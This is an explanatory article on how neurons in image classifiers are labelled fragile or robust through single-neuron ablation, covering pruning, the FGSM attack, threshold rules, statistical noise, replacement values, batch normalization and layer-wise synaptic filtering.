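# Fragile and robust neurons in image classifiers: how they are told apart and whether the split is stable

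## What it means to call a neuron fragile or robust

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of small feature detectors called neurons, whose numerical settings come from training on labeled pictures. Deleting some neurons from a trained network costs almost no accuracy, while deleting others lowers it substantially. Pravin, Martino, Nicosia and Ojha (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, call a neuron fragile if removing it lowers accuracy by more than a stated threshold, and robust (or "null") if removing it changes accuracy little. "Fragile" therefore describes how the network's accuracy depends on the neuron, not how easily the neuron itself breaks.

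### One image through a small classifier

An example network with few enough neurons to count takes as input a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a 28 × 28 grid of gray values, from 0 for background to 1 for full ink.

The first layer has eight kernels, each a 3 × 3 grid of numbers called weights. The network places a kernel over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the kernel one pixel along and repeats. Suppose each row of the kernel is −1, 0, 1. The sum is 3 over a patch with ink only in its right-hand column and 0 over a patch of even gray. One full sweep gives a 26 × 26 grid of sums, which are high along the left edges of pen strokes. This grid is the kernel's output channel, also called a feature map. A final step,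 the ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero.

In a convolutional layer like this one, a neuron is one kernel together with the channel it produces. Other writers call this a filter or a unit. For example, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for an entire feature map.

The second layer has sixteen kernels. Each takes all eight channels as input, so it has 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 weights. The network then averages each of the sixteen resulting channels to a single number, and a last layer computes ten weighted sums of those numbers, which are the class scores for the ten digits. The network predicts the digit with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low score. An epoch is one pass through the training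 images, and a training run is one complete training from one random starting point, or seed.

Many convolutional networks add batch normalization between the sums and the ReLU. This step rescales each channel. For a value $z$ it outputs

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and variance for that channel, stored during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

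Test accuracy is the share of images not used in training that a network classifies correctly. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small non-convolutional digit classifier that reached 94.64% test accuracy on MNIST. They then set all the incoming weights of a single neuron to zero and tested the network again without retraining it. This procedure is called ablation, and the resulting loss of test accuracy is the accuracy drop. The drop was 44.5 percentage points for neuron 12 of the first layer and 1.4 points for neuron 6. A class accuracy drop is the same measure calculated on images of a single class. For neuron 12, it exceeded 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, was around 30 points on 6 and 8, and was below 10 points on the other four digits.

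In a convolutional layer, an experimenter can zero the kernel's weights or, as Morcos and colleagues did, overwrite its output channel with zeros. Batch normalization can make these two edits differ. Zeroing the weights feeds zeros into the normalization step, which turns them into the constant $\beta-\gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$, and if that constant is positive, it passes to the next layer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists other common replacements besides zero, including the neuron's average output and its output on a different image.

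### Lesions and pruning

The logic of ablation comes from neuroscience. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes how Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked specific impairments to local brain damage in the nineteenth century. In the best-known later case, the patient H.M. lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. Such evidence is causal, but a patient may have had other problems before the lesion, and a damaged brain reorganizes itself.

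Neither difficulty arises in an artificial network. The experimenter keeps an exact copy of the intact network, and the remaining weights stay frozen after the damage. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, point out that neuroscientists cannot delete neurons as precisely as one can in an artificial network.

The psychologist Karl Lashley removed between 14% and 50% of the cortex of 19 rats that had learned a maze. According to *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, he concluded that brain functions must be spread across the whole brain. If a classifier's computation were spread that evenly across its neurons, no single neuron would stand out, and the labels "fragile" and "robust" would describe little.

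The other caution is that an accuracy drop is evidence that a network needs a neuron for a given test, but it does not show what the neuron computes. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated an old video game chip and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games they tried. Some transistors were needed for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they carry out simple operations like addition that are not specific to that game.

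*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the term ablation into engineering. It also notes that machine learning papers now use "ablation study" for almost any comparison with and without a component, usually with the change made before training. The labels fragile and robust depend on the narrower, surgical sense of removing part of a trained network.

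The second source is pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by removing parts that it can do without. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed to rank neurons by relevance and trim the least relevant. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, give the definition:

$$\rho = E_{\text{without the neuron}} - E_{\text{with the neuron}},$$

where $E$ is the network's error. With the share of wrong answers as the error, this is exactly the accuracy drop. Mozer and Smolensky avoided calculating it for every neuron. They attached an imaginary gate to each one, open at 1 and shut at 0, and used the derivative of the error with respect to the gate as an estimate.

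*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) later did the full calculation, removing single feature maps from VGG-16, a large convolutional classifier, after further training on bird photographs. In both layers plotted, many removals barely changed the loss, and a few raised it a great deal. The loss was measured on the training images, and it can change while test accuracy does not. The method requires one pass over the images for every neuron. *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still treats that as too much computation for wide layers and large datasets, and uses a fixed number of trial removals instead.

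People prune a network by finding neurons they can remove. Pravin, Martino, Nicosia and Ojha were more interested in the neurons that must be kept, because they suspected that adversarial attacks disturb those most.

### The attack that prompted the labels

An adversarial attack changes a picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the classifier gets it wrong. The 2021 paper uses the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

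$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x,y,\theta)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step.

If a gray pixel is stored as 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a step of one unit changes it to 121 when the gradient at that pixel is positive and to 119 when it is negative. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so gradients of 0.002 and 5 have the same effect. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the attack clips its results to the valid range, so a pixel already at 255 cannot go higher. The attack shifts all pixels at once. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of about this size to change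 the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet on a photograph of a panda.

Such tiny steps work because they add up. In a weighted sum of $n$ pixels whose weights have average size $m$, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a step of 0.1, the sum grows by 3.92, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not simple weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that would fool the classifier.

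The formula contains $\theta$, so whoever runs the attack needs the network's weights. From this the 2021 paper argues that an attack may fall mainly on the neurons with the most influence on accuracy. To identify those neurons and test the idea, the researchers removed kernels one at a time from the first convolutional layer of three networks of different depths, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, trained on MNIST or on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They called a kernel fragile if accuracy without it fell below the average accuracy over all the single removals, as Ojha (2024) restates the rule in the slides *Fragility, robustness, and antifragility in deep neural networks*. They chose the first layer because every later layer depends on its output.

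### Three things the word can describe

In this literature "fragile" can refer to three measurable quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One quantity is how much accuracy on clean images falls when a single neuron is removed. The labels "fragile neuron" and "robust neuron" depend only on this quantity.

Another measure is how much an attack changes a neuron's output. The experimenter runs a clean image and its attacked version through the same intact network and measures the distance between the neuron's two output channels. The absolute values of the weights in the edge kernel above add up to 6, so an attack with step $\epsilon$ can change each sum by at most $6\epsilon$. How much that change matters depends on the later layers. If they give the channel almost no weight, its output can change a lot even though removing it would have almost no effect on the network's final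 output. An indispensable neuron may also hardly react to the attack, because FGSM chooses the direction of each pixel's change to raise the final loss, and those changes can cancel out within a kernel. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether attacks disturb the fragile neurons most.

"Fragile" can also describe a whole network that loses accuracy under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues report that one type of network misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST images, and that training on attacked images reduced this to 17.9%. In most writing on adversarial attacks, a "robust" network is one with a low error rate on attacked images. These error rates measure the whole network, so they don't show whether any individual neuron is fragile or robust.

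*Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (Pravin, Martino and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, makes the overlap harder to avoid because its labels can rest on internal stress (removing weights), external stress (attacking the images), or both. The introduction describes the parameters most susceptible to attacked inputs as fragile, while the formal definition compares accuracy under stress with a baseline. Any report of a result from this work should therefore specify which stress produced it.

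### Weight, neuron, layer, network

The labels also apply at different scales. The small digit classifier has 1,384 weights in all, leaving out the added constants.

| Level | What the experimenter removes | Size in the small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | one number in one kernel | 1 weight |
| Neuron | one kernel and its channel | 9 weights in the first layer, 72 in the second |
| Layer | some or all of the weights of one layer | up to 72 in the first layer, up to 1,152 in the second |
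| Whole network | weights from all layers at once | up to 1,384 |

The 2021 paper labels neurons, while Pravin and colleagues label layers and whole networks and add a third label, antifragile, for those whose accuracy stays above the baseline. Their method zeroes all weights within a given range of values, so it may remove two weights from one kernel and five from the next without removing either kernel entirely. A layer can be fragile on this test without containing any neuron that is fragile on its own. For example, if two kernels are identical, the network may keep its accuracy when either one is removed but lose accuracy when both are.

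### What could change the label

The label "fragile" or "robust" describes a neuron at one moment, in one network, on one set of images. Whether the label is stable depends on which of these changes.

Further training is the simplest case. Kernel 5 is the same kernel after 10 epochs and after 100, with different weights, so an experimenter can compare the labels kernel by kernel.

Neurons cannot be matched by number across training runs. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training images, so runs with different seeds end with different weights even when their accuracy is nearly the same. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network five times with different seeds; four runs ended with an overall error rate of 0.77% and the fifth with 0.83%. But kernel 5 in one run need not correspond to kernel 5 in another, because swapping two kernels along with their outgoing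 connections does not change the network's output. Comparing runs therefore requires either pairing neurons that respond alike or using a coarser measure, such as the share of fragile neurons in each layer.

Neurons are even harder to match across architectures, because the number of layers and of kernels per layer may differ and some neurons may have no counterpart. Changing the dataset makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in the fragile and robust labels. A network trained on digits usually needs new training before it can classify photographs, so the difference could come from the images or from the random seed unless the experimenter repeats the training several times on each dataset.

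An attack changes only the test images, not the network. An experimenter can repeat the removals on attacked images and see whether removing the same neurons still causes the largest drops in accuracy. Or they can leave the network intact and measure whether the attack changes the outputs of fragile neurons more than those of robust ones, as the 2021 paper did. The two tests can give different results because a neuron may remain essential on attacked images even if the attack hardly changes its output.

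## Labelling neurons by removing them one at a time

The procedure in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* needs a trained network, a set of test images and a way of switching off one kernel. It covers only the first convolutional layer, which has 64 kernels in a standard ResNet:

1. Remove kernel $i$ and leave every other weight as it was.
2. Classify all the test images and record the accuracy, $A_i$.
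3. Restore kernel $i$ and go on to the next, until each of the $k$ kernels has had its turn.
4. Average the recorded accuracies: $\bar A=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}A_i$.
5. Call kernel $i$ fragile if $A_i<\bar A$. Otherwise call it null, or robust.

With 64 kernels and 10,000 test images this takes 640,000 classifications, few enough to repeat at several points in training, as the researchers did. They note that removing several kernels together would need a different method. In a ResNet-50, 37% of the first-layer kernels came out fragile, which is about 24 of 64. (The paper gives this figure for an MNIST network trained for 10 epochs in its results, and for a CIFAR10 network trained for 50 epochs in its conclusion.)

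These steps do not use $A_0$, the accuracy of the intact network. If $d_i=A_0-A_i$ is the accuracy drop for kernel $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average drop in the layer, then $A_i<\bar A$ is the same condition as $d_i>\bar d$. The rule's threshold is therefore the layer's average drop, which changes whenever any one kernel's drop changes.

### A label that depends on the other kernels

Suppose a layer has eight kernels and the intact network's accuracy is 75.87%, the figure *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* reports for ResNet-50 on CIFAR10 after 100 epochs. Removing kernels 1 to 8 one at a time leaves accuracies of 75.8, 75.8, 75.7, 75.7, 75.6, 75.6, 75.5 and 60.0%. The mean is 73.7%, and only the accuracy without kernel 8 is below it. Kernel 8 is therefore labelled fragile and the other seven robust, which matches the large gap between 60.0% and the other accuracies.

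If removing kernel 8 left 75.5 instead of 60.0, and every other entry stayed the same, the mean would rise to 75.65. In terms of drops, the threshold would fall from 2.16 points to 0.22. Kernels 5, 6 and 7 would change from robust to fragile, although their own entries had not changed. Kernel 8 would still be fragile, even though its drop had shrunk from 15.87 points to 0.37.

A larger layer reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. Among 64 kernels, the same 15.5-point change would move the mean by 0.24 points, which is most of the 0.3-point spread among the seven ordinary kernels in the example.

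The rule also labels some kernels fragile in every layer, unless all the accuracies are equal, because at least one accuracy must otherwise be below the average. It would do so even if the drops in a layer ranged only from 0.01 to 0.03 points. The rule can also label kernels robust when removing any one of them lowers accuracy a lot, which contradicts the plain meaning of the word. For example, if removing a kernel lowered accuracy by 10 points for half of the kernels and by 12 points for the other half, the rule would label the first half robust.

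The share of fragile kernels reflects the shape of the accuracy distribution. About half of the kernels are fragile when the accuracies are spread evenly around their mean, and fewer are when a few very damaging removals lower that mean. A share of 37% therefore suggests a tail of damaging removals, but it doesn't measure how damaging they are. For the same reason, one network can have a higher share of fragile kernels than another without losing more accuracy when kernels are removed.

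### Other places to draw the line

The obvious alternative is a fixed tolerance: a neuron is fragile if its removal costs more than, say, 2 points. Pravin and colleagues mention ±2% as an example of a tolerance, although their formal definitions leave the value open and apply it to a score for a layer or network rather than to one neuron's drop. Another option is to fix the share instead of the size and call the most damaging 10% or 25% of removals fragile. Applied to the eight kernels, the three rules give these fragile sets:

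| Rule | Kernel 8 leaves 60.0 | Kernel 8 leaves 75.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy below the mean | 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Drop above 2 points | 8 | none |
| Lowest quarter | 7, 8 | 7, 8 |

The fixed tolerance is the only rule that labels each kernel by its own drop in accuracy. However, someone has to choose the number, and the same number can be strict for one network and lax for another. The ResNet-50 in the 2021 experiments scored 99.42% on MNIST, misclassifying 58 of 10,000 digits. A 2-point drop adds 200 errors, which more than quadruples the total. On CIFAR10 the same architecture started with 2,413 errors, so 200 more is an increase of about 8%. A tolerance stated as a proportion of the original errors would treat the two cases differently, and the concept of fragility gives no basis for deciding which version is right.

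A percentage cut-off suits pruning, where an engineer knows how much of the network has to go. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) rank hidden neurons in vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers, by how much each neuron's output varies between inputs. They then remove a chosen percentage, starting with the neurons that vary least. Removing 20% of these neurons from a model called DeiT-Base lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 81.73% to 80.87% before any further training. Removing 55% lowered it to 57.58%. The percentage rule labels the removed neurons as removable in both cases, so the label doesn't indicate how much accuracy the model will lose.

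Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, apply a percentage cut-off to individual weights, which they call "weight-level neurons", rather than to kernels. They rank the weights by the accuracy lost when each one is zeroed, rank them again by absolute size, and compare the top 10% of each ranking. On CIFAR-10, the two groups share slightly more than 25% of their members. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so large weights matter more often than chance would predict, but size is a poor substitute for zeroing each one.

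Another option is to compare removing a neuron with a random removal of similar size. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) applies a random rotation to a layer's neurons, which produces an equal number of random mixtures of their outputs, and then ablates those mixtures. Removing a real neuron reduced overall accuracy more than removing a random mixture did, but the difference was small. It was clearer for accuracy on individual classes. If removing a random mixture lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on average, a neuron whose removal lowers it by 0.4 is hardly special, wherever it falls relative to the layer's mean.

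### How many images stand behind a label

All of these rules treat the accuracy drop as known, but it is an estimate from a finite set of images. MNIST and CIFAR10 each have 10,000 test images, so a difference of 0.1 points corresponds to ten images. In the second version of the example, ten images separate the robust kernels 3 and 4 from the fragile kernels 5 and 6.

Removing a neuron usually breaks some correct answers and repairs some wrong ones. Suppose that an ablation breaks 150 and repairs 110. The accuracy drop is $(150-110)/10{,}000$, or 0.4 points. If the neuron made no real difference to accuracy, each of the 260 changed answers would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. In 260 tosses the expected number of heads is 130 with a standard deviation of about 8, and 150 is about two and a half standard deviations too many. In one formula,

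$$z=\frac{150-110}{\sqrt{150+110}}=\frac{40}{16.1}\approx 2.5.$$

This is McNemar's test. It uses only the images whose status changed, which makes it much more sensitive than treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples. At an accuracy of about 76%, the difference between two separate samples of 10,000 images would have a standard error of 0.6 points, so a drop of 0.4 points would not be statistically significant.

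For one neuron chosen in advance, $z\approx2.5$ passes the usual 5% standard, which requires 1.96. But the procedure tests 64 kernels, and if none of them mattered, about three would still pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 64 and so requires $z$ to reach about 3.4. The kernel in the example fails this stricter test, since with 260 changed answers it would have needed a net loss of about 54 images, or 0.54 points.

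A kernel can fail the test because removing it has no effect or because there were too few images to detect one, so failing does not show that it is robust. An interval helps because it shows how large the drop could plausibly be. After the same correction, it runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 points. This is entirely below a tolerance of 2 points, so the kernel can be called robust at that tolerance with some confidence, even though it is unclear whether its true effect is zero. On 1,000 images with 15 breaks and 11 repairs, the drop would again be 0.4 points, but the interval would reach 2.1, and the kernel would have to be labelled "undecided". With enough images, even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant. The test therefore works best when it is used to account for noise alongside a tolerance that sets how large a drop must be to count.

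The mean-accuracy rule labels every kernel and leaves none undecided. If 64 kernels were all equally unimportant, chance would put about half of them below the mean, and a fresh set of test images would give a different half. A quick check is to label the kernels on 5,000 of the test images and again on the other 5,000. Any kernels that switch labels do so without any change in the network, so one should expect at least that rate of switching when comparing labels across epochs. The check covers only the choice of test images, and differences between training runs add further switching.

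The problem becomes severe when the removed part is tiny, such as a single weight. Chen and colleagues held out a tenth of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images for testing, so accuracy can take only 6,001 values. ResNet-18 has around 11 million weights. If accuracy were measured after removing each weight in turn, more than 1,800 weights would share each value on average, and most of the ranking would consist of ties. The researchers acknowledge that removing single weights from large networks changes accuracy by little more than noise. They consider their ranking most reliable on LeNet-5, a very small early convolutional network. They report no variance estimates or significance tests. Their 25% overlap is probably a rough figure for the ResNets.

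Some methods for ranking neurons do account for uncertainty around the cut-off. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores a kernel by its average contribution across many random combinations of the other kernels, instead of by one removal from the full network. It puts error bounds on each score and, to find the top $k$ kernels, continues sampling only those whose bounds still include the cut-off. In SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, most kernels needed few samples, while a small group near the $k$-th place needed many. The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the order from sampling every kernel heavily. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same stopping rule to select neurons in networks that learn one task after another. A similar approach would suit fragile and robust labels, because some kernels need far more images than others. Kernel 8 in the first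 version of the example needs very few, while kernels 4 and 5 in the second may need far more than are available.

### What takes the neuron's place

When an experimenter removes a neuron, the next layer still needs a number in its place, so the experimenter has to supply one. That choice can affect the drop in accuracy, and testing on more images will not correct a drop that measures the wrong thing.

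Removing a neuron usually means setting its output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. For example, a neuron that outputs 2 on every image carries no information about the image. If its outgoing weights to two neurons in the next layer are 0.5 and −1, it always adds 1 to the first and −2 to the second, and training has adjusted the rest of the network to those amounts. Setting the neuron's output to zero removes them and may lower accuracy considerably, which makes the neuron look fragile. Setting its output to 2 instead would change nothing, so the same neuron would be labelled perfectly robust.

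The second edit can even become permanent. If the next layer computes $Wa+b$ from the outputs $a$, replacing output $a_j$ by a constant $c$ is the same as deleting the neuron and changing the bias to

$$b'=b+c\,W_{:,j},$$

where $W_{:,j}$ holds the neuron's outgoing weights. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves this equivalence as part of a general theory of replacing neurons. Berisha and colleagues use it to fold each pruned neuron's average output into the next layer. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) had earlier proposed measuring a neuron's importance by the penalty for replacing it with its mean. In that account a unit is dead if it produces no useful information or if the rest of the network ignores it. The neuron that always outputs 2 is dead in the first sense. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is dead in the second, and for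 that one the choice of replacement makes no difference.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion is the loss of what the neuron's output revealed about the current image. Spoofing is the harm from the substitute itself, which can make later layers treat the image as a different one, or put them into a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures how much the network needs the neuron. Any replacement that does not depend on the image deletes everything, so among such replacements the differences in damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore choose the constant that does the least damage:

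$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal L\big(M(X;a),\,M(X)\big).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact network's output on input $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is drawn at random, such as the neuron's output on some other image, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for different constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve the constant by gradient descent.

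They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The components they removed were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, which are much larger than a single neuron. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation did and 33.0% of the damage that mean ablation did. By this measure, most of the damage recorded under zero ablation was spoofing. Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for kernels in an image classifier, but in any network, optimal ablation raises the loss no more than zero or mean ablation does. However, the constant that gives the lowest loss may not give the highest accuracy, and the fragile and robust labels depend on accuracy.

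The labels under the mean-accuracy rule would not change if zeroing exaggerated every neuron's drop by the same factor, but they could if zeroing changed the order of the drops. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from zero and mean ablation in seven language models. In five of them, the two sets of drops had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The average outputs in these models were close to zero, so the two edits were nearly the same. In GPT-2, where many averages were well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Most convolutional classifiers look more like GPT-2 in this respect, because their neurons pass through a ReLU and cannot output negative numbers, so any neuron that is ever active has an average above zero.

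Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. They computed the mean separately for each position in the feature map, so a crude average over the whole map cannot be the reason. A likely explanation is that zero is a common output after a ReLU, while the mean often is not. Take a neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, which it never outputs. Replacing its output with 0 changes nothing on 90% of images, while replacing it with 1 changes the output on every image. The mean still gives a slightly lower average squared error, 9 compared with 10 for zero.

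That comparison shows what the case for the mean rests on. Asiaee shows that if the class scores depend linearly on the neuron's output and the aim is to keep the squared change in those scores small, the best constant is the mean, and the remaining cost is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a_j)\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert^2,$$

the variance of the neuron's output times the squared length of its outgoing weights. Deeper in a network, with more ReLUs between the neuron and the class scores, linearity fails and the best constant can be something else.

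The formula also shows a weakness in labels based on variance alone. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no predictions. The variance rises a hundredfold, and the squared length of the outgoing weights falls by the same factor, so their product is unchanged. When Asiaee rescaled neurons in this way, by factors between 0.01 and 100, the sets of neurons that variance-based pruning kept in functionally identical networks overlapped no more than random sets would. Rescaling does not affect the accuracy drops from the two common edits, replacing a neuron's output with zero or with its mean, because zero stays the same and the mean scales with the output. It can change the accuracy drop if the output is replaced with a fixed constant such as 1.

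Whatever replaces the removed neuron, the experimenter has to measure the drop in accuracy before any retraining, because retraining can remove most of the drop on which the labels depend. Asiaee used several methods to choose which neurons to prune from the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and then retrained each pruned network. All of them ended within 0.7 points of the original 84.62% accuracy, including the one whose neurons were pruned at random.

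### What batch normalization leaves behind

In a network with batch normalization, zeroing a kernel's weights sets its channel to the constant $\beta-\gamma\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$, so the experimenter may substitute a constant without having chosen one.

Take a channel with a stored mean of −0.4, a stored variance of 0.25, a scale $\gamma=1$ and a shift $\beta=0.3$. The intact channel's normalized values average 0.3 over the training images, with a standard deviation of 1. With the weights at zero, the output is

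$$1\cdot\frac{0-(-0.4)}{\sqrt{0.25}}+0.3=0.8+0.3=1.1$$

at every position of every image (leaving out the tiny constant in the denominator). It is positive, so the ReLU lets it through. If the intact channel's normalized values follow a bell curve, their average after the ReLU is about 0.57. The supposedly removed kernel now emits nearly twice its usual average, everywhere. Had the stored mean been +0.4, the same calculation would have given −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

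| Edit | Next layer receives, stored mean −0.4 | Next layer receives, stored mean +0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the kernel's weights | 1.1 | 0 |
| Zero the output after the ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Substitute the mean output | about 0.57 | about 0.57 |

The leftover constant is what the channel would emit wherever the kernel's sum is zero. For a kernel that detects left edges, that is its ordinary response to a patch of even gray, so zeroing the weights gives the later layers the values they would get from this channel if the whole image were even gray. This is arguably a more natural way to remove an edge detector than forcing its output to zero. For a kernel whose sums are rarely near zero, the constant can be far from anything the next layer normally receives. The constant also depends on a software setting. If the normalization step computes its mean and variance from each batch of test images,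 as it does during training, a zeroed channel has a mean of zero and emits $\beta$, here 0.3.

Pravin and colleagues saw this effect in whole layers. When they zeroed all the weights of certain convolutional layers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, the network lost only a little accuracy. These layers included the first convolution in a block of the second stage, the corresponding convolution in the third stage, and a shortcut convolution in the fourth. The researchers attribute the result to the batch normalization step after each zeroed layer, which still passes on features retained from the training images.

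That can be only part of the explanation. The leftover constants come from training, but they are the same for every test image, so they cannot help the network tell a horse from a ship. Information about the image must reach the output some other way. Each ResNet block adds the outputs of two parallel paths, one through its main convolutions and one through a shortcut, so zeroing a layer on one path leaves the other intact. The constants may still help by keeping the sum closer to the level that later layers received in training. The first convolutional layer has no parallel path. With all 64 kernels zeroed, every image would produce the same class scores, and accuracy on CIFAR10's ten equally common classes would be exactly 10%.

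Batch normalization also seems to change how much networks rely on single neurons. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and the networks with it kept their accuracy much better as more feature maps were removed. They overwrote the feature maps' outputs rather than the weights, so a leftover constant is unlikely to explain the difference. A robust label in a network with batch normalization may therefore reflect something learned during training, or it may come from how the experimenter switched the kernel off.

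The second possibility may apply to the 2021 labels. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* describes removing one neuron at a time from the layer's parameters, and in a standard ResNet, batch normalization directly follows the first layer. If the researchers removed neurons by zeroing weights, they replaced each of the 64 kernels with its own constant, which was zero for some and well above zero for others. Part of the difference between two kernels' accuracy drops would then come from their stored batch-normalization means and shifts. Repeating the 64 removals with each kernel's output set to zero, and again with it set to its mean, would show which kernels keep their labels under all three methods.

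## Scoring layers by removing weights in steps

Testing a whole network by removing one kernel at a time takes a lot of computation. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 kernels, so testing each of them on 10,000 images takes 48 million classifications, and the tests have to be repeated at every stage of training. Pravin and colleagues instead score whole layers, using a procedure called synaptic filtering. They zero a layer's weights in 25 steps, according to the weights' values, and measure accuracy along the way. Counting both ends of the range, this takes 26 tests per layer, or about 5.5 million classifications for the 21 layers of a ResNet-18 that have weights to filter.

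The method appeared as a preprint in 2023, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in February 2024. Pravin and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two compact classifiers, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet. They trained each network on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Training lasted 100 epochs, and they saved a copy of the network every 10. The accuracy curves are averages over three training runs. The researchers filtered the layers one at a time in a "local" analysis and all together in a "global" one. Neither analysis changed the batch normalization steps.

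### Three ways to sweep through the weights

The filters work on a scale that runs from 0 at the lowest weight in the layer to 1 at the highest. A threshold $\alpha$ moves along this scale in steps of $\Delta\alpha=0.04$. The high-pass filter zeroes every weight at or below the threshold and keeps the rest:

$$\tilde\theta=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\theta\le\alpha,\\ \theta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

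As $\alpha$ rises, the high-pass filter removes more weights until none are left. The low-pass filter starts from the other end and zeroes every weight at or above a falling threshold. The pulse filter zeroes only the weights in a band of width $\Delta\alpha$ around the threshold and restores them before moving to the next band, so the damage does not accumulate as it does with the other two filters.

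"High" and "low" refer to a weight's signed value. A weight of −0.4 is lower than a weight of 0.01, so the high-pass filter removes it earlier, even though it usually affects the sum far more. The edge kernel described earlier has rows of −1, 0, 1, and it gives 0 on a patch of even gray because the negative and positive weights cancel. Once the threshold has passed zero, its rows are 0, 0, 1. A patch of even gray at 0.5 then gives 1.5, and a patch completely covered in ink gives 3, the same as a left edge. The kernel now responds to any ink in its right-hand column, whether or not there is an edge. Some of the accuracy lost here is therefore due to spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense.

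Pravin and colleagues average the curves from the three filters to map how a layer's response develops over training, but their score formulas use only the high-pass curve.

### The baseline and the score

Two layers can lose the same amount of accuracy at the same threshold when one has lost a tenth of its weights and the other has lost half. To allow for this, the method compares accuracy with a baseline that falls as weights disappear:

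$$\bar\phi_i=1-\frac{\phi_i}{\phi},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the number of weights removed at threshold $i$ and $\phi$ is the total number in the layer. If a tenth of the weights are gone, the baseline is 0.9. It represents a layer with neither a surplus nor a shortage of useful weights, in which every removal costs its proportional share of accuracy.

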